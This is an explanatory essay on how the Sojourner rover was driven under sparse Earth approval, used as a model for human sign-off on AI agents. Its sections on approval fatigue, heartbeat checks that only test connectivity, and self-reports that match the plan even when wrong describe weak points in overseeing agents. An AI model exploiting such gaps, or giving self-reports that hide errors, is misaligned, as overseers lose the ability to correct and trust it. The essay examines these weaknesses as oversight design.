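# Sojourner's Earth-approved driving as a model for sparse human approval of AI agents

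## The rover, the signal delay and the question about AI agents

Sojourner was a six-wheeled rover that drove on Mars in the summer of 1997. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built and operated it as part of the Mars Pathfinder mission, and it was the first wheeled vehicle to work on another planet. Nobody could steer it live because a radio signal took more than ten minutes to reach Mars and the command link was very slow. Operators normally sent the rover one set of commands a day.

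People who use AI agents have a problem that looks similar. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files. Its users want it to keep working under human authority, but the human is often busy or asleep. This raises the question of how far the Mars arrangement applies to an agent that may act only after occasional human sign-off. The answer depends largely on what people on Earth approved, which was less than the phrase "Earth-approved driving" suggests.

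### The vehicle and its lander

Sojourner was 65 centimetres long, 48 wide and 30 tall, with a mass of 10.5 kilograms, according to JPL's *Mars Pathfinder Rover*. It carried a spectrometer to rocks and patches of soil to measure which chemical elements they contained. It was also a $25 million test of how wheels, sensors and automatic steering would behave on Martian ground.

The lander that brought Sojourner to Mars relayed all messages between the rover and Earth, and its stereo camera photographed the rover and the terrain around it. The rover tracked its position by dead reckoning, which means estimating position from wheel turns and heading changes with no outside reference, so errors built up. Wilcox and Nguyen (1997), in *Sojourner on Mars and Lessons Learned for Future Planetary Rovers*, report that operators did not know the rover's true position until they examined the lander's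 pictures at the end of the sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours 39 minutes). The pictures were independent observation, meaning evidence of what a machine did that does not come from the machine's own report.

NASA planned a rover mission of seven sols, with a possible extension to 30 and the main goals all within about ten metres of the lander. The rover worked for 83 sols. According to Wilcox and Nguyen, it drove on 49 sols, covered about 100 metres in a path that nearly circled the lander, and took measurements at 16 sites (nine rocks and seven patches of soil). Contact ended on 27 September 1997, when the lander's power system failed. The lander had relayed the rover's signals, so controllers could no longer reach the rover even if it still worked.

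### Three limits on communication

The signal delay was only one of the reasons Sojourner had to navigate for itself. NASA's *MFEX Rover System and Operations Overview* (1996), written before launch, lists "light time delay, limited bandwidth, infrequent opportunities" as separate reasons, and adds the need to react at once to unknown terrain.

Light-time delay is the time a radio signal takes to travel between Earth and Mars. NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Landing Press Kit* (1997) gives it as 10 minutes 35 seconds on landing day, 4 July, and a few seconds more on each of the next two days. A second page titled *Mars Pathfinder Rover*, which reproduces a text from NASA's space science data centre, gives a range of 10 to 15 minutes for the whole mission. A question and its answer take twice as long. An operator who saw the rover heading for a ledge would have seen it at least ten minutes late, and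 an order to stop would have taken another ten minutes to arrive.

Sources differ on the command rate. Encyclopedias give 250 bits per second for the uplink, the radio link that carries commands from Earth to the spacecraft. NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Lander Description* gives a nominal 125 bits per second through the main antenna, and 7.8 through the backup antenna in an emergency. The two larger figures may well be compatible. NASA's engineers called their rates conservative because they included a margin of 3 decibels, meaning that the signal would arrive with about twice the power the rate required. Using that margin would allow roughly 250 bits per second. At 125 to 250 bits per second, commands went up at between 15 and 32 characters of text a second. Data came down faster, at about 600 bits per second into one of NASA's 34-metre dishes and 2,700 into a 70-metre dish, so controllers could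 learn about the rover's situation more quickly than they could respond to it.

Earth also had limited opportunities to send commands. The rover team expected to send one command sequence per sol. A command sequence is an ordered list of commands that people write on Earth and send as one unit, and that the machine carries out without further contact. *Mars Pathfinder Mission Operations Concepts*, by Sturms, Dias and colleagues, describes the planned daily schedule. Commands would go up in the Martian morning, once the overnight data had shown that the spacecraft was healthy. Communication would run from 7 in the morning to 2 in the afternoon, local solar time. The remaining 17 hours were for analysing the data, replanning and producing the next sequence, with two hours to spare.

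Seven hours is long enough for nearly twenty exchanges at the speed of light, but the team planned for only one. Exchanges were therefore scarce mostly because of the lander's limited solar power and the work people had to do to decide what came next. On some sols the team could not send commands at all. NASA's *Mission Sequence Planner Report* for sol 47 notes that there would be no uplink on sol 48, and the planner included enough stored activity to last until the morning of sol 54.

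An AI agent running on a company's servers has negligible signal delay and plenty of bandwidth. But like Sojourner, it has few opportunities to get approval, because the person who has to decide is available only now and then.

### Why people want agents to need few sign-offs

The software developer Simon Willison describes how a coding agent works. A skilled person sets it a clear task. The agent writes code, runs it, inspects the result, edits the code if there are errors and tries again. It may also search the web or look up documentation. The loop continues until the agent reaches a loosely defined state of "done".

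A single task can therefore contain dozens of actions, and a cautious user could ask to approve or reject each one before the agent carries it out, which is called per-action approval. This takes time, since the agent sits idle until the person answers, and the person cannot do much else. It can also reduce safety. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that excessive oversight reduces the benefit of delegating and can also make the reviews themselves worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. This decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests pile up is usually called approval fatigue. If the effect is large, fewer approvals might give better control than many, but its size has to be determined from experiments and records of real use.

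The same paper proposes that an agent do routine work without review, within limits declared beforehand, and turn to a human for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The agent should also ask when it is unsure what the user wants, so that it does not spend hours on the wrong thing. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, similarly says that full autonomy is rarely appropriate and that operators can adjust the amount of autonomy for each task and tool.

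### Four ways to govern a machine's action

People usually use the phrase "human in the loop," which covers too many different roles. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the human may set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch, intervene, inspect the finished product or investigate an accident, and that each role comes with different information and a different workload. Comparing a rover with an agent requires separating only four arrangements, which differ in who comes up with the action and when the human decides.

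A human can decide what the machine should do and write the command without any input from it. Sojourner's operators did this with a command called Move, which drove the rover a set distance with its hazard sensing switched off. They used it for short drives over ground that looked clear in the lander's pictures.

A machine can propose actions for a person to accept or refuse, either one at a time or by batch approval, where the person accepts a whole plan or group of actions at once. The person can judge only what the proposal shows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the low-level commands that later carry it out. UT Austin lecture slides on coding agents also treat approving the plan and approving the result as separate decisions.

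A standing rule is a permission or prohibition that someone sets in advance and that applies without further approval. Sojourner's software blocked the rover's motors until the lander had released it, and treated the lander's position as a hazard to avoid. An AI agent's rules might permit edits anywhere in one folder and forbid deletions. Developers often keep such rules in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session. The UT Austin slides advise deleting obsolete notes from it, because a stale instruction misleads every later session.

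Finally, people can rely on the machine to stop itself. Sojourner abandoned a drive if its bumper touched something or if the time allowed for the drive ran out. It also stopped about once every vehicle length to confirm that it still had radio contact with the lander. This regular check is called a heartbeat, and further movement can be made to depend on it. The counterpart for agents is what *Externalization in LLM Agents* calls escalation triggers, which halt the work and call in a human when the system detects sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. How useful such a stop is depends on the detector. Sojourner's bumper was a physical switch, whereas an agent's confidence is its own estimate and may be high even when it is wrong.

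In practice, a single instruction mixes these arrangements. When an operator sent Sojourner to a chosen spot, the operator wrote the destination and a time limit, the rover enforced the time limit, and a standing rule set the tilt at which the rover had to halt.

### What Earth did and did not approve

Sojourner drove without asking Earth's permission for each move, although popular descriptions of Mars driving tend to suggest otherwise. Brian Cooper, its main driver, explained before the landing that his team would study the terrain in three dimensions, choose a path and send the rover instructions each day. Those instructions often named waypoints, which are positions the rover must reach by a path it works out itself. Between waypoints the rover relied on hazard avoidance, which means that it detected rocks, drops and slopes and steered around them. Operators could not have approved the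 individual turns, because these depended on rocks that the rover's sensors found along the way.

The two arrangements differ most when no human responds, because an agent that needs approval for each action waits, while Sojourner carried on. Before each command, the rover checked whether the lander was holding a new sequence for it, usually found none, and proceeded with the old one. The engineers also prepared for a long loss of contact by storing contingency sequences of commands in advance, so that the spacecraft could go on doing useful work alone.

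This correction needs two qualifications. First, Earth did give approvals in the ordinary sense at a few dangerous moments. Under the plan for the first sols, the team would examine pictures of the ramps, meet to decide whether the rover could safely drive off the lander, and only then release the commands. Second, the rover's freedom between waypoints was partly theoretical. Jeffrey Biesiadecki of JPL calls Sojourner the first spacecraft with onboard autonomous driving, but relays an earlier report that the mission greatly underused this ability, partly because the operations team was so cautious.

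Sojourner thus ran on written commands, with standing rules and automatic stops around them. It sent Earth no proposals to accept or refuse. With an AI agent, the user usually supplies a goal, the agent comes up with the actions, and the human reviews them. Anyone who cites the rover as a precedent for approving an agent's actions has to account for that difference first.

### Comparisons already in print

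Nobody appears to have published a full comparison of how Sojourner was commanded and how humans approve the actions of AI agents. It has to be assembled from the work of engineers who operated Mars rovers and of researchers and developers who study agents, two groups that seldom cite each other.

Several works are related to this question. An essay in Fortune (2023) presents Mars rover teams as a model for working with AI, but its subject is jobs and teamwork. *Agent Mars* (2026) places AI agents in simulated operations on Mars, with one-way delays of about 4 to 21 minutes, and says that existing agent software often lacks an explicit chain of command and enforces few safety limits. *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) is about diagnosing faults when Earth is too far away to help. Both papers apply agents to space, whereas the question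 about approvals is whether a practice from space operations can be applied to agents on Earth.

In a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), Hu compares agents with robots, though not with rovers. Hu notes that a robot's designers must choose how often it observes the world, perhaps 50 times a second, while agents have often inherited the rhythm of a conversation, in which they take a turn, run a tool, wait for the whole response and take another turn. Hu argues that this rhythm is a design choice even where no one consciously made it. The same could be said of how often an agent asks for permission.

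Human approval of an AI model's plan has been tried once on Mars. In December 2025, JPL engineers had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, plan a route of about 400 metres for Perseverance, a much larger rover than Sojourner that landed in 2021. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model wrote the waypoints, and the engineers ran them through a simulation, made minor changes and sent them. They made one change because ground-level pictures, which the model had not seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor. People with better information than the model corrected and accepted its plan before the rover moved. That is closer to batch approval than to letting AI control the rover for two days, which is how Semafor's *NASA trials AI-powered driving of Mars rover* (2026) described it.

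## How Sojourner was designed to be commanded from Earth

Sojourner's operators wrote each day's commands themselves, working from pictures, unlike the engineers who corrected Claude's route for Perseverance. JPL's engineers described the system in detail in August and September 1996, about ten months before the landing.

### From the evening's pictures to the next day's commands

At the end of each sol of driving, the lander's camera took a stereo picture of the rover. According to NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Rover Description*, the operator then viewed the picture on a graphics workstation, together with parts of a wider panorama and pictures from the rover's own cameras. The operator laid a three-dimensional model of the rover over its image until the two matched. The model's location and heading went into the next day's command file and replaced the rover's dead-reckoned estimate, so one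 day's navigation errors did not carry over into the next.

Operators could also place the model anywhere in the scene, at any heading, to see whether the rover could cross the ground there, as Wilcox and Nguyen describe. To set a waypoint, the operator moved a cursor to the spot and clicked, and the workstation wrote the command.

Clicking on a spot in a stereo picture selects one pixel in the left image and the matching pixel in the right. An accurate mathematical model of both cameras converts the two pixels into a position on the surface. NASA's engineers expected this position to be accurate to about 6 centimetres at a range of 10 metres, assuming the operator could place the cursor to within a tenth of a pixel. Slack in the camera's mounting could add to the error. They estimated that one degree of uncertainty in the camera's direction would shift the point sideways by about 25 centimetres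 at that range (the trigonometry gives 17), but they could compensate if the rover and its goal both appeared in the same pair of pictures. After the mission, Wilcox and Nguyen put the overall accuracy at 2 to 3 percent, or 20 to 30 centimetres at 10 metres.

The operator combined the waypoints with the scientists' and engineers' other requests. A day's plan could include many activities. In NASA's outline for the rover's first sol on the surface, the rover was to stand up, drive down the ramp, go to a waypoint, photograph the lander, run an experiment on dust, lower its spectrometer to the soil and take measurements for an hour. It would shut down for the night while the spectrometer kept collecting data, and wake from time to time to check its condition.

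Nobody could predict how long a drive over unknown ground would take, so each command started when the one before it finished. Operators inserted Wait commands where the rover had to resynchronize with the lander. Bresina, Golden and colleagues describe the sequences as time-stamped in *Increased Flexibility and Robustness of Mars Rovers*, which seems to contradict this. The two accounts are probably compatible, because NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Rover Command Dictionary* (1996) includes Wait commands that specify a clock time, so a sequence could contain both fixed times and open-ended drives.

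### Checks on Earth, on the lander and on the rover

A finished sequence passed through several checks before any wheel turned.

| Place | What the check covered |
|---|---|
| Control workstation, on Earth | The operator judged the route in the stereo scene, and the software refused values outside set limits. |
| Seqgen, the mission's sequencing program, on Earth | The program confirmed that the sequence's identification number suited the type of lander memory it was bound for. |
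| Lander | The sequence stayed in storage until a lander command released it by number. |
| Rover, on receipt | The computer looked for transmission errors and invalid commands. |
| Rover, before each command | The computer checked the number and range of the values, the mission phase and the available power. |

Seqgen received the rover's whole command sequence as a block of hexadecimal data inside a single lander command and, according to NASA, did not validate the contents. It merged a separate file of comments about those commands into the mission's timeline of events. Anyone who relied on that timeline was therefore reading the rover team's description of the plan, which Seqgen could not compare with the commands. The workstation also produced a readable version of the sequence, which would have been better to review.

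Only people therefore judged whether a drive was sensible, using the previous evening's pictures. The later checks tested whether the commands were well formed and whether the rover could carry them out.

The rover started every exchange with the lander and asked for a command sequence when it was ready for one. *Mars Pathfinder Rover Vehicle Software Design Document* (Morrison, Nguyen and Mishkin, 1996) specifies that if the rover found an error in a new sequence, it would reject the copy and ask for another, in case the radio link had corrupted the first. If the sequence still had errors after retries, the rover accepted it and ran the valid commands. A plan with a step missing can be worse than no plan, but error flags reduced this danger by making the rover skip later commands after one had failed.

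The rover could also reject a valid command, for example one that needed a motor it had marked as failed. Morrison and Nguyen, in *On-Board Software for the Mars Pathfinder Microrover*, report that the biggest complaint in testing was that "it sometimes thinks too much, overriding our commands". This happened when the engineers had temporarily removed a part and forgotten to tell the software. Operators could overrule the rover by forcing any device's status to "good" or "failed", which the rover would not then change.

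### Driving to a waypoint

The command Go to Waypoint gave the rover a pair of coordinates, measured from the lander, and a time limit in minutes. Until it arrived or had to give up, the rover repeated a short cycle:

1. It drove forward by one wheel radius, 6.5 centimetres, and stopped.
2. Five lasers projected stripes of infrared light onto the ground ahead, and the front cameras recorded where the stripes fell. On flat ground each stripe appeared in a known place in the picture. A rock displaced the stripe, and a drop made it disappear.
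3. The computer converted these positions into a coarse map of heights and searched the map for hazards.
4. If it found one, the rover turned on the spot and scanned again, and went on doing so until it found a gap at least as wide as itself.
5. If the way was clear, it steered toward the goal and started the next step.

The software searched the map for three patterns. A missing reading close to the rover suggested a drop, a large height difference between neighbouring points suggested a rock or a hole, and a large difference between the highest and lowest points on the map suggested a steep slope.

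The map was very coarse. NASA's operations overview describes a five-by-five grid of 25 points, but NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Rover Engineering Dataset Description* gives a four-by-five grid of 20. The second figure is more likely to be right for the rover that flew, since it describes the channels that returned the actual measurements. A reading could also be missing for harmless reasons. A front wheel blocked a laser if the suspension lifted it high enough, and a beam could fall into a rock pit too narrow for the camera to see into. The telemetry recorded every missing reading as a height of minus 179.2 millimetres, and NASA cautions analysts not to conclude that the rover had driven up to a hole of that depth.

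When the rover met a hazard, it turned to whichever side required the smaller turn. It kept turning the same way on later scans at that spot so it did not swing back and forth between two rocks. Once it found a gap wide enough to turn around in, it drove straight ahead until the rock was alongside and then curved back toward the goal. For a narrower gap, it used a manoeuvre called "thread-the-needle", in which it lined up midway between the two hazards and drove straight until it had room to turn. If it met another obstacle first, it backed straight out and kept looking.

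The procedure took the rover back to the goal without turning on the spot. The rover drove straight if it was already pointing the right way, followed an arc with a radius of about 2 metres if its heading was off by less than about one radian (57 degrees), and followed an arc with a radius of about 1 metre if it was off by more. Wilcox and Nguyen explain that turning on the spot toward the goal would have trapped the rover in dead ends, presumably because it would have turned back to face the same wall each time. After sol 49, when operators switched off the erratic gyroscope that measured the rover's turns, the software replaced the arcs with straight drives and turns on the spot.

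Sojourner had no map of the area and did no real path planning. After getting past a hazard, it deleted all record of the manoeuvre. An operator who set a waypoint was therefore approving an end point, a time limit and a procedure for reacting to rocks. A ten-metre drive took about 150 cycles, and sending the choice at each stop to Earth would have made the drive take days.

Wilcox and Nguyen give the test for arrival as dX × dY < 100 mm², where dX and dY are the remaining distances north and east. Taken literally, this test would count the rover as having arrived anywhere due north of its goal, where dY is zero, so the real code presumably used a stricter one. If an obstacle sat on the goal, the rover accepted a looser threshold of 500 mm² and reported success.

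Move was a much simpler command. The operator specified the steering angles and a number of wheel-encoder counts, and the rover drove continuously until it reached that number. It did no laser scans on the way, so it could not detect hazards ahead, but it still monitored tilt, contact, its motors and its distance from the lander. Any hazard that these sensors found ended the drive, because the rover was not allowed to work around hazards during a Move. Morrison and colleagues' design also has no heartbeat in this mode. JPL intended Move for driving off the lander and as a fallback.

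A third driving command, Find Rock, used the waypoint cycle but treated a rock as the destination. If the rover reached the given coordinates without meeting one, it searched outward in a rough spiral. It could not recognise a particular rock, so scientists who wanted to measure a certain boulder could only tell it, in effect, to stop at the first rock near a given point. The operator then had the rover turn around and back up until sensors on the spectrometer touched the rock.

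The rover reported on each command after finishing it. For waypoint drives, the report included the height map from every step, so engineers could work out afterwards why the rover had turned. Each error report carried a code identifying the exact place in the software that produced it. Operators could set a severity threshold below which errors went unreported. Morrison and Nguyen explain that this kept a serious fault from flooding the link with useless data. The rover also sent the actual readings from sensors it had marked as unreliable, so people could check its diagnosis.

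### Permissions set in advance

Before a drive, operators used several settings to determine how much the rover could handle by itself. One of these, the risk level, determined what counted as a hazard. It could be minimum (the default), medium or maximum, and each level had its own limits for tilt, suspension flexing, temperature, voltage, current and height differences in the laser map.

The hazard mask determined what the rover could do about a hazard once it had found one. NASA's command dictionary lists a separate switch for each of the following:

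- a sensor reading outside its safe limits
- contact with an object
- loss of the heartbeat
- an obstacle in the laser map
- driving toward the lander when already close to it
- a stalled motor

If a switch was on, the rover could try to get around that kind of hazard and continue; otherwise, it abandoned the drive. To get around an obstacle in the laser map, the rover turned away from it. After contact or excessive tilt, it first backed up, then turned and tried again. Morrison and Nguyen describe the permission as applying only to hazards other than those in the laser map, but the dictionary has a switch for these as well, so an operator could order a drive that would end at the first rock.

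The two settings were independent, so an operator could be lenient in one and strict in the other. With risk at maximum and every switch off, the rover would accept steep and rough ground but give up as soon as it met anything worse. With risk at minimum and every switch on, it would class many things as hazards and try to work around them all. The rules for an AI agent can also set separately which actions count as risky and what the agent may do when it comes to one.

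A waypoint also had to be within 10 metres of the rover's current position, or 30 metres in the extended mission. This limit would have blocked a drive toward a badly mistyped coordinate, though not toward one that was wrong by a metre or two. The rover stored a table of acceptable values for adjustable settings, such as the distance between heartbeats, and refused any value outside it.

Sojourner used error flags to avoid carrying out commands that depended on a failed step. The software had eight flags, for problems such as a failed device, an invalid command or a command that ran out of time. While any flag was set, the rover skipped most commands and reported each one it skipped. Operators usually began a group of related commands with one that cleared the flags. Suppose a group told the rover to drive to a rock, press its spectrometer against the surface and take a measurement. If the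 drive failed, the rover would skip the rest of the group rather than spend up to ten hours measuring the wrong thing. It would resume at the next command that cleared the flags. Operators could also tell the rover to ignore a particular flag, so that type of error would not affect later commands.

This let operators write "if this fails, skip the rest", but not "if this fails, do that instead". Bresina and colleagues note that the daily sequences contained no explicit contingencies. They wanted later rovers to have a command language with branches, and tested one on a Russian-built rover in the Mojave Desert in February 1999. Sojourner did have one useful built-in response, which was to take a picture after a failed drive, by default with its left front camera, so that people could see what had stopped it.

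### Provisions for silence

At each heartbeat during a waypoint drive, the rover signalled the lander and drove on only after the lander acknowledged. If no acknowledgement came, the rover backed up by half its length and tried again. This was a sensible first move because contact had worked a short distance back. If contact returned, the hazard mask determined whether the rover could resume the drive or had to abandon it.

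This heartbeat tested only the radio link to the lander, so the rover would have passed every test even if the whole operations team had been asleep. A check that an AI agent can still reach its server has the same weakness, since the server may be running with nobody watching.

In the extended mission, the rover responded to a lost heartbeat only by logging an error. The command dictionary does not give the reason, but NASA's engineers required the rover to be able to operate beyond the lander's horizon, which would have been hard if it retreated whenever it lost contact. The relaxed rule gave the rover more range but removed one of its automatic stops, after the main goals were complete.

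Operators ended each day's sequence with spare "runout" commands so that the rover would have something to do if the next sol's instructions arrived late.

After a longer period without a valid command sequence, the rover started a stored programme that its designers called contingency operation. Only a valid sequence could reset the timer that triggered it. A reply from the lander that it had no new commands showed that the local radio link worked, but it did not reset the timer. Operators therefore had to send a sequence even to keep the rover idle. According to NASA, an empty sequence containing only the End of Sequence command was enough.

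The designers stored a separate set of commands for each of two communication failures. If Earth lost contact with the lander, the lander would send the rover sequences from its Backup Mission Load, coordinated with the lander's own activities. The rover would run them like any other sequences, and NASA's engineers describe it as "unaware" that anything was wrong. If the rover and the lander lost contact with each other, the rover would use the Contingency Mission Load in its own memory. It would keep transmitting data without waiting for acknowledgement, in case the lander could still receive it, and return to normal operation as soon as a new sequence arrived.

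The rover selected its contingency sequence according to the mission phase. The primary mission's sequence kept the rover in place, and *Sol 86 Rover Sequence Planning Report* (Mishkin, 1997) lists identical positions for its start and end. The extended mission's sequence allowed driving. Another planning report, for sol 97 (Mishkin, 1997), proposed switching the rover from the extended sequence back to the primary one "to prevent further driving" for six sols, but contact had already ended by then. JPL's *Mars Pathfinder Winds Down After Phenomenal Mission* says the rover was probably circling near the lander and trying to communicate with it. The mission phase that operators had set in advance therefore determined whether the rover would stay still or move when nobody could reach it.

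The engineers also planned for damage to the rover's software. At every start, the computer checked its main memory, and if the contents were corrupt, it ran a small program called Rover Lite from permanent memory. Rover Lite supported about half of the usual commands. It had no waypoint navigation, only a command that turned chosen motors on for a set time, so operators would have had to specify more of each movement themselves. Morrison and Nguyen compare it to a remote-controlled toy.

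### Replacing a sequence that was already running

By default, Sojourner finished its current command sequence before starting a new one. When the rover found that the lander had a new sequence, it requested only the first part. If the first command was Abort Sequence, the rover switched off its motors, discarded the rest of the old sequence and fetched the rest of the new one. Otherwise, it ended the exchange and left the new sequence on the lander until it had finished the old one. An Abort Sequence command anywhere else in a sequence only produced an acknowledgement.

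The rover checked for an abort between commands and at intervals while it was waiting or idle, but its design included no such check during a drive. After the signal delay, an abort still had to wait for the lander to release it and for the rover to finish its current command. At 0.4 metres a minute, a ten-metre drive took 25 minutes even without the stops for scanning. Abort Sequence could therefore be used to change the plan, but it would have been of little use for stopping the rover in an emergency. The designers relied on the rover itself to respond to sudden trouble. Contact with an object, a drop in power or an expired time limit triggered an interrupt, which the computer handled at once.

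The rover also did not check for abort commands while a setting called Hold Communication was on. Operators could use this setting during spectrometer measurements, which needed long periods without interruption, because the rover could not power the spectrometer and the radio together. The rover was probably standing still at such times, which limited the risk, but receiving a new plan still competed with the scientific work for electrical power.

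### Settings left open before the flight

In August 1996, NASA's engineers had not yet decided how many hours of silence should trigger the contingency sequence, according to their overview. The software design labels some functions "extra credit", meaning that the programmers would add them if they had time. Operators could change many of the other settings from Earth on any sol, including the risk level, the hazard mask and the length of each step.

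The documents are good evidence of how the engineers meant to divide decisions between people and the rover, but weak evidence of how the team divided them on Mars. The existence of a switch that let the rover back away from a stalled wheel does not establish that anyone ever turned it on. Biesiadecki relays a report that the rover's autonomy was underused, which suggests that operators often kept decisions they could have delegated. The defaults also suggest this, since the risk level stayed at minimum until someone on Earth raised it.

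## What happened when Sojourner drove on Mars

Sojourner's team logged its plans and results throughout the mission. These logs and Wilcox and Nguyen's later analysis show how much of the rover's autonomy its operators used and what happened when a drive or radio session went wrong.

### How operators drove the rover

Sojourner covered 100 metres on its 49 driving sols, or about two metres a sol. At its top speed of 0.7 centimetres a second, it could have driven that distance in about four hours. The record includes some instructive incidents, but it is too short to establish how often things would go wrong over a longer distance.

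For the first 12 sols, operators mostly sent low-level commands: Move, Turn, and the command that backed the spectrometer up to a rock. Wilcox and Nguyen explain that they did this because the ground near the lander had almost no obstacles. After that, operators used waypoints when they thought the rover might have to get past rocks or drops. A single sequence could contain several waypoints. For example, the schedule for sol 26 had four, with pauses to photograph two rocks on the way.

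Wilcox and Nguyen name sols 24 and 33 as the occasions when the rover showed it could cope with rough ground, but there were others. Mars Pathfinder's public status page, *Past Rover Operations* (1997), reports that by sol 21 the rover had driven about 3 metres autonomously to a rock called Souffle and used its lasers to centre itself on the rock.

The log for sol 35, NASA's *Traverse Hazards (Detected)*, describes two more drives of this kind, both toward a cluster of rocks the team called the Rock Garden. On the first, the rover climbed an obstacle so large that its suspension blocked the right-hand laser, but it still finished the drive. On the second, it detected an obstacle on its far left that was 18.3 centimetres high, slightly more than the rover's ground clearance of 17 centimetres. It turned right by 45 degrees, moved forward about 7 centimetres, detected another obstacle straight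 ahead and turned back to the left. The first obstacle was still there, but the lasers no longer picked it up and the rover kept no map of it, so the rover drove on to its destination.

Even on that sol, operators specified more of the driving than the rover did. Their seven Move commands totalled about 4.4 metres, while the two waypoint drives covered about 3.4 metres in a straight line.

Several of the people who planned and drove these routes later wrote about them. *Experiences with operations and autonomy of the Mars Pathfinder Microrover* (Mishkin, Morrison and colleagues, 1998) describes the rover's ability to choose its own actions on unmapped ground as unique among robotic space missions until then. Yet *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) reports that Mishkin and colleagues judged that the team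 had underused this ability, partly out of caution. That judgement is credible because people who had built the system had little reason to understate how much they used it.

Unreliable sensors were probably another reason operators raised the risk level above its default. The rover sensed its tilt with three accelerometers, and at least one gave false readings that could abort a drive. After sol 12, NASA (1997) advised operators to mark this sensor as bad for every Move and Turn. For a waypoint drive, they were to switch it back on, raise the risk level to 2 (presumably medium) and send the same waypoint twice. If a false reading ended the first attempt, the rover would clear the error and try again with the sensor off. Raising the risk level for this reason did not mean that operators trusted the rover more. The problem persisted, and on sol 35 the rover logged more than 150 hazard readings,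 most of them from the accelerometers, while completing every command without an error.

It is hard to know how Sojourner would have done with more freedom, because it was only one vehicle and it stayed within about ten metres of a fixed camera. The ground was easy at first but became harder. Douglas Smith writes in a Caltech magazine that the rover spent 33 sols in the Rock Garden after sol 38. Just before that, planners at NASA (1997) recommended measuring one of the nearby rocks while they could, because the rover was heading into "pretty rough terrain" and might not reach many of the others.

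The operators were also unusually well qualified. Wilcox and Nguyen name eight colleagues who, with them, created the rover's control and navigation system and then operated it on Mars. No drive wrecked the rover, perhaps as much because of these ten people's caution as because of its hazard avoidance.

### Sols without new commands

The team sent the rover no new commands on 14 of the 83 sols, or about one in six. NASA's *Mission Operations Uplink Reports* (1997), the index to the planners' logs, marks 12 of these sols "No rover uplink": 34, 38, 48, 50, 51, 59, 61, 63, 65, 69, 82 and 83. It also lists no rover operations for sol 31 and no activities for sol 46, which the status page labels a "No uplink day". All 14 came after sol 30, the end of the extended mission that NASA had originally planned.

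On at least two more sols, the team prepared commands that apparently never reached the rover. The first was sol 7. Before each uplink, a ground station swept through a range of radio frequencies so that the lander's receiver could lock on. That day, the station at Goldstone in California began its sweep at about 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. To save power, the lander turned its receiver on only at set times, and it was not due to turn on until 1:46. The team lost the whole session because of this 11-minute mistake, which the operators did not discover until 9:12 that evening, when they were about to start receiving data.

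Meanwhile, Sojourner was using spare commands from sol 6, which would soon run out. NASA's planners warned that if the next sequence did not reach the rover by the afternoon of sol 8, it would start its stored contingency programme, which "could be hazardous" in its current configuration. They were probably worried because the rover was partway up a rock called Yogi and still had to back down. The designers had meant the programme to be a safe response when no new commands arrived, but whether it was safe depended on where the rover was at the time.

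The second case was on sol 43, when a spacecraft reset seems to have kept a drive sequence from getting through. A milder failure came on sol 25, when a transmission error prevented the planned drive, but the rover still turned 120 degrees on the spot to test its accelerometers.

Subtracting sols 7 and 43 leaves at most 67 sols on which the rover received a new plan. When planners knew they would be out of touch, they gave the rover undemanding work. The schedules for sols 31 and 46 contain dust experiments and no driving. Someone who leaves an AI agent running overnight could similarly give it only work that is easy to undo.

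### The planned, reported and true paths

After the mission, Wilcox and Nguyen compared the path drivers had told the rover to take, the path it reported taking, and the path it actually took. They got the planned path from the command files and the reported path from the rover's telemetry. To find the actual path, they searched more than 1,000 stereo images from the lander and found 272 that showed wheel tracks. A program then triangulated the ground positions of points along the tracks. The reconstructed path has gaps where no image showed the tracks, and it is unreliable where the rover drove over its own tracks.

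The lander did not photograph the rover after every command, so the error of each command could not be measured. Error was instead measured once per sol, by comparing the rover's estimate of its final position with the driver's correction, which was saved in the next day's command file.

The path Sojourner reported closely matched the planned one, but it would have matched even if the rover had been badly lost, because Sojourner steered by its own estimate of its position. It adjusted its course until that estimate agreed with the waypoint, then reported the estimate to Earth. Any error in the estimate changed where the rover went but did not appear in the report, and only the lander's pictures revealed it. A log that an AI agent writes about its own work could match the plan for the same reason.

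The drive on sol 33 shows how large the error could be. The plan was to drive to a point about 4.5 metres away, but the rover stopped early when its suspension flexed beyond a limit (Morrison 1997). Its engineers then recorded two positions for the rover, labelled "Rover thinks" and "Driver thinks".

| | Metres south of the lander | Metres west of the lander | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned end of the drive | 4.91 | 2.63 | 47° |
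| "Rover thinks" | 5.72 | 1.23 | 313° |
| "Driver thinks" | 5.91 | 0.06 | 341° |

The rover's estimate was off by about 1.2 metres and 28 degrees. According to that estimate, the rover had stopped 1.6 metres short of its goal, but it was really about 2.8 metres short. The driver's figure had errors too, but at this range they should have been less than 20 centimetres.

Most sols may have been better than this. NASA's *Subsystem Reports* give a gap of only 11 centimetres and 8.5 degrees at the start of sol 18.

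At the end of sol 35, the rover was 8 centimetres from its last waypoint by its own estimate, and the engineers logged the day's drive as free of errors. They entered three question marks in the space for the driver's estimate, presumably because nobody had yet measured the rover's position from a picture.

Wilcox and Nguyen put the average heading error at about 6.8 percent, apparently of all the turning the rover did in a sol. At that rate, turns adding up to 180 degrees would leave the rover pointing about 12 degrees off course. If it then drove three more metres, it would end up more than 60 centimetres to one side.

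They blamed the gyroscope for most of this. For 55 turns, they could compare its readings with turns calculated from the wheel counts, and the two disagreed more when the rover turned right. This suggested that the gyroscope was drifting to the left, which was consistent with pictures usually showing the rover to the right of its reported path. Wheels slip, so wheel counts are an imperfect check, but slip seems to have mattered little. On sol 4, when the rover drove straight and the gyroscope's error was low, the distance error was also low. Later tests suggested that electrical noise from the rover's power converters had caused much of the drift.

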